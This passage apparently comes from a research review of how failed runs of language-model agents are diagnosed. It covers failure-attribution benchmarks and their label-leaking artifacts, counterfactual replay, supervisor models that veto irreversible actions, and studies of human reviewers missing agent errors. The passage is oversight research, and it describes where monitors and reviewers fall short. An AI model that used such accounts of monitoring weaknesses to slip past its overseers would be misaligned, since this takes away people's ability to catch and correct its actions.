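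Because these agents work in software, researchers can often restore an earlier state and run the agent again from there, which they can't do with a patient on warfarin.

### Naming the step that broke a run

*Failure attribution* is the task of naming the decisive step of a failed run. Its benchmarks give a judge, usually another language model, the record of the run and compare the judge's answer with a label. On Who&When, an early benchmark from 2025, the first judges named the labelled step in 25.5% of runs in one set and 8.8% in the other. In *CatchBench* (2026), the best of eleven judges, GPT-5.5, got 45% right, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 got between 45% and 50%.

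Interpreting such scores requires knowing how well a judge could do without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, worked this out for simple rules that always name the first, middle or last step. Most of their own failed runs come from agents serving simulated airline or retail customers.

| Failed runs | Best simple rule | Accuracy of the rule |
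|---|---|---|
| Retail, Llama 8B | Last step | 96% |
| Airline, Llama 8B | Last step | 88% |
| Airline, Llama 70B | Last step | 67% |
| Airline, Gemma 27B | Last step | 41% |
| Airline, Qwen 7B | Last step | 15% |
| Who&When, written by hand | Last step | 12% |
| Who&When, generated by algorithm | First step | 16% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Middle step | 5% |

In the first three groups, always naming the last step beat every method the team tested, including GPT-4o as a judge. The range of 67% to 96% applies only to these three groups, although Canale and Soulis cite it as a result about existing benchmarks in general.

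The rule does so well there because of how Naagarajan and Streif chose the labels. For each failure, they labelled as decisive the first action after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final database. If the agent gave up while the goal was still achievable, they labelled the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Among 596 failures of the smaller Llama agent, only 66 (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could confirm. When the team scored only confirmed steps, the simple rules did only about as well as random guessing.

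In the other 89% of those failures, no single action put the goal out of reach, so blocking a harmful action could not have made the run succeed. An overseer could only have refused to let the agent stop. The share of failures with a decisive step varies widely, though. Replay confirmed one in 87.4% of GPT-4.1's failures on a set of telecom tasks.

Some of the judges' errors are also disagreements about what "decisive" means. A judge tends to name an early cause, while the label marks the later point where the agent gives up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained their labeling convention to one open model, its accuracy on the second group in the table rose from 41% to 85%.

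### Clues that give the label away

Many benchmarks create failures by inserting an error into a run, which can leave traces unrelated to the mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an extreme case in Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When. One of its agents plays a text game and records its reasoning at each step. After the inserted error, the benchmark's software resumed the run without recording any more reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs.

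GPT-4.1 named the right step in 58.8% of these runs. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of the two untrained judges in this test fell by at most 9.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with mistakes agents made on their own. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word-counting classifier that reads each step separately and so can't check one step against another.

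| Kind of failure | Word-counting classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted error (108 runs) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Agent's own mistake (55 runs) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The overall tie comes entirely from the mix of runs. An overseer of honest agents faces the second kind of failure, where the classifier is much worse. The two rows also differ in the kinds of task, so the inserted errors may not explain the whole difference.

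### Attribution scores for language-model agents

Researchers use failure attribution to find the step that caused a failure, and feature attribution to find the inputs behind an output. They adapted feature attribution to language-model agents in 2025 and 2026, but most of the new methods have the same problems as the older ones.

Shapley values are also hard to apply to text because they divide up a number, so someone has to choose a number to represent what the agent wrote. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) notes that there is no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids part of the problem by crediting single tokens (words or parts of words) in a source text for an answer to a question, but it doesn't deal with runs of many steps.

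Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, explain one action of an agent by the history that led to it. They split the history into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$, such as a user's message or a tool's result, and reveal them to the model in order. The score of a component is the increase in the log-probability of the action $a$ when the model receives it:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

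The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring components by how much the action's probability falls without it and how well that sentence alone supports the action.

In one of their cases, an agent moves a parcel delivery from the front door to the garage after a user reports heavy rain. The method gives the highest scores to the agent's updated notes on the weather and the level of risk. This is a sensible account of the choice, and it covers the agent's memory, which many older methods leave out. But it is still behaviour attribution, so it does not show whether the parcel will be safe in the garage.

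Revealing the history in order also favours whatever comes first. If two messages warn of rain and either alone would be enough, the first gets nearly all the credit. Shapley values would split the credit between them.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs that they had constructed. Five human annotators marked the sentences they thought had led to the action. In 94% of the components tested, the method's top sentence was one that all five had marked, compared with 81% for removing one sentence at a time. The test therefore measures agreement with human expectations, and a method that found a real but surprising influence would score lower.

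Several other methods change what counts as a player or a payoff:

- Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, treats the agent's tools as players and compares its responses with different sets of tools. The scores show which tools shaped a response, not what the response led to.
- *SkillShapley* (2026) treats the steps of a written procedure as players and uses the agent's benchmark performance as the payoff. This is a form of outcome attribution, but it evaluates instructions over many tasks and not a particular action.
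- *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among several agents from the record of a single run. It needs no reruns, so it can't test what would have happened if one agent had acted differently.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, applied SHAP to whole runs. A language model checked 50 airline runs for six kinds of fault, and a logistic regression predicted success from the results. SHAP ranked whether the agent called its tools correctly among the three most important features, yet runs with tool errors succeeded more often than runs without them (70% versus 57%). Chaduvula and colleagues point out that the SHAP scores explain the regression's predictions, not why a particular run failed.

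To include delayed effects, an attribution method must run the agent to the end of the task. Kim and Park (2026) do this in *IMPACT-VLA* for a robot policy that receives camera images, joint readings and a written instruction. They divide a successful run into phases and treat each input in each phase as a separate player. They hide a player by replacing that input throughout its phase, then let the robot continue in simulation and record whether it completes the task. In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases.

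These scores reflect what happens later, but the replacement inputs are mostly artificial. The main one for a camera is the average of many images, which no camera would produce. Explaining one finished run with four phases and four inputs would also take more than 2,000 simulated runs, using the 128 joining orders that Kim and Park sample.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

*Counterfactual replay* also continues the run, but changes an action and leaves the inputs real. Canale and Soulis use it to score diagnoses without any labels:

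1. A judge receives the record of a failed run and is told only that it failed. It names one step and one replacement action.
2. The software restores the state just before that step and checks that every earlier observation is identical to the record.
3. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone. This happens five times, because the agent's choices are partly random.
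4. The software does the same five times with the agent's own original action at that step, as a placebo.

*Causal repair* is the success rate after the replaced action minus the success rate after replaying the agent's own action. If $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the causal repair of replacing action $a_t$ with $a'$ at step $t$ is

$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

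The subtraction matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and kept the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online retailer. Agents compensate customers for late deliveries, process product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy, a second customer with the same name, or a memo that changes the delivery dates but has a harmless title. At the end of each run, a program compares the refunds, cancellations, stock and emails with the correct result.

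Canale and Soulis kept only stable failures. A failed run counted as stable if the agent failed at least two of three new attempts at the task, and if replaying its own action at the run's first irreversible step succeeded at most one time in five. This left 62 runs with an average of 66 steps.

One of these runs shows how much the exact intervention matters. The agent paid several refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an incomplete email.

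| Step | Replacement action | Successes after replacement | Successes with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a complete email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | Pay a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

A benchmark with step 43 as its label would count steps 34 and 42 as equally wrong answers. In replay, changing step 34 usually makes the run succeed, while the change at step 42 causes failure in continuations that would often have succeeded.

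Of 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. No difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order means little. Thinking time can matter more than the choice of model, since Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points at its highest reasoning setting. No model could repair 5 of the 62 runs, perhaps because some runs contain several independent mistakes.

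Canale and Soulis also tested whether always intervening at the last step would work as a shortcut. They forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step of every run but let it choose the new action. Its causal repair fell from +45.2 to +28.1, a loss of 17.1 points. They tried this with only one model, but the loss is clearly larger than chance would explain. The last step is still sometimes the right place to intervene. When models chose it themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded, typically because the run lacked only a final action.

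Finding a step where a correction would repair a run is different from finding the original cause of the failure. In the refund example, either making the agent read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 could work. For a veto, the later step may be more useful to know because it is the last chance to prevent the loss.

### Supervising a run as it happens

Judging a run already known to have failed is much easier than overseeing one in progress, so in the second part of ReplayRCA, a supervisor model follows a run without knowing how it will end. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor receives the task, the list of tools, the record so far and the proposed action. It can let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it.

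The 87 runs are the 62 failures and 25 runs that were going to succeed. Each intervention subtracts 5 points, and the net score is the average over all the runs.

| Supervisor | Causal repair after the fact | Causal repair live, failing runs | False alarms | Net live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
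| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing runs afterward but the weakest at supervising them live. It scored 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor on the same failures, and it was the only one of the four models tested in both roles with a significant difference. So skill at explaining failures is not a safe basis for choosing a supervisor, although one model is too few to show how common this gap is.

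The way GPT-6.1 Sol intervened may explain this. In 81% of the failing runs, it had the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, while the other supervisors did so in less than half. It also tended to intervene early. An agent that reads the right document early still has to make the later decision itself, and can repeat the mistake. When GPT-6.1 Sol made corrections after the fact, it placed them closer to the mistake.

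The supervisors distinguished failing runs from successful ones fairly well, but 71% of the runs were failures. If only 5% of runs failed, GPT-6 Luna's interventions would lose slightly more points than they gained. Repairs would add about 0.05 × 32.9 = 1.6 points per run, while interruptions would subtract 5 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.32) = 1.8 points. This calculation is rough because the false-alarm rate, 0.32, was estimated from only 25 runs.

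False alarms were otherwise almost harmless, because the supervisor usually replaced one acceptable refund or email with another and the agent still finished the task. A veto without a replacement could be more harmful, because it could leave a necessary action undone. It might also fail to correct a real mistake, since an agent that has misread the refund policy will probably propose the same refund again. Canale and Soulis did not test vetoes without replacements, so their results show how well a supervisor can supply a better action, which requires more knowledge than recognising a bad one.

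OpsWorld is also an unusually convenient setting for oversight because its tools always respond in the same way, the correct result is known exactly, and the agents' mistakes are unintentional. A single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but 210 task attempts produced none stable enough to use.

### People who review an agent's steps

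Runs in the live test averaged 17 irreversible actions, and a person who had to approve each one might soon stop reading carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call this approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that agents produce more plans, tool calls and results than people can follow, and that long use of automation weakens the skills an overseer needs.

An automatic monitor could reduce the work of review by selecting which runs to check. Naagarajan and Streif built one that compares an agent's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. If the monitor flags 10% of good runs and 5% of all runs fail, only a quarter of its alerts correspond to real failures. If 1% of runs fail, only 6% of alerts do. The monitor also scores a run by its most unusual step, so the score for the complete run is available only after any irreversible action has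 happened.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how well people find errors in an agent's record. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent on three tasks. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Many participants found the record long and repetitive.

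The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was tested on different tasks, so task difficulty may partly explain the differences. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake because the sequence of steps may be sensible even if the agent carried out one of them badly.

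For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant place in the full record. Participants judged four runs with this interface and four with the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
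| Seconds to recognise a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48 (37 instead of 35). People who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, but with so few participants this could be due to chance. Of the three effects, only the rise in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does.

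The check marks in the new interface may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green check mark. A system that generated such lists from the agent's reasoning could repeat the agent's mistakes. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) lets a reviewer ask more specific questions, such as which policy governed an action, and traces the answer through the visible record. That could shorten the search, but a record of what the agent relied on would not reveal a price it never looked up.

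Participants in the third study reviewed finished runs and could look up the answers in a browser. They spent almost four minutes on each run and still misjudged about a quarter of them. If each irreversible action took that long to review, a run with 17 of them would take more than an hour.
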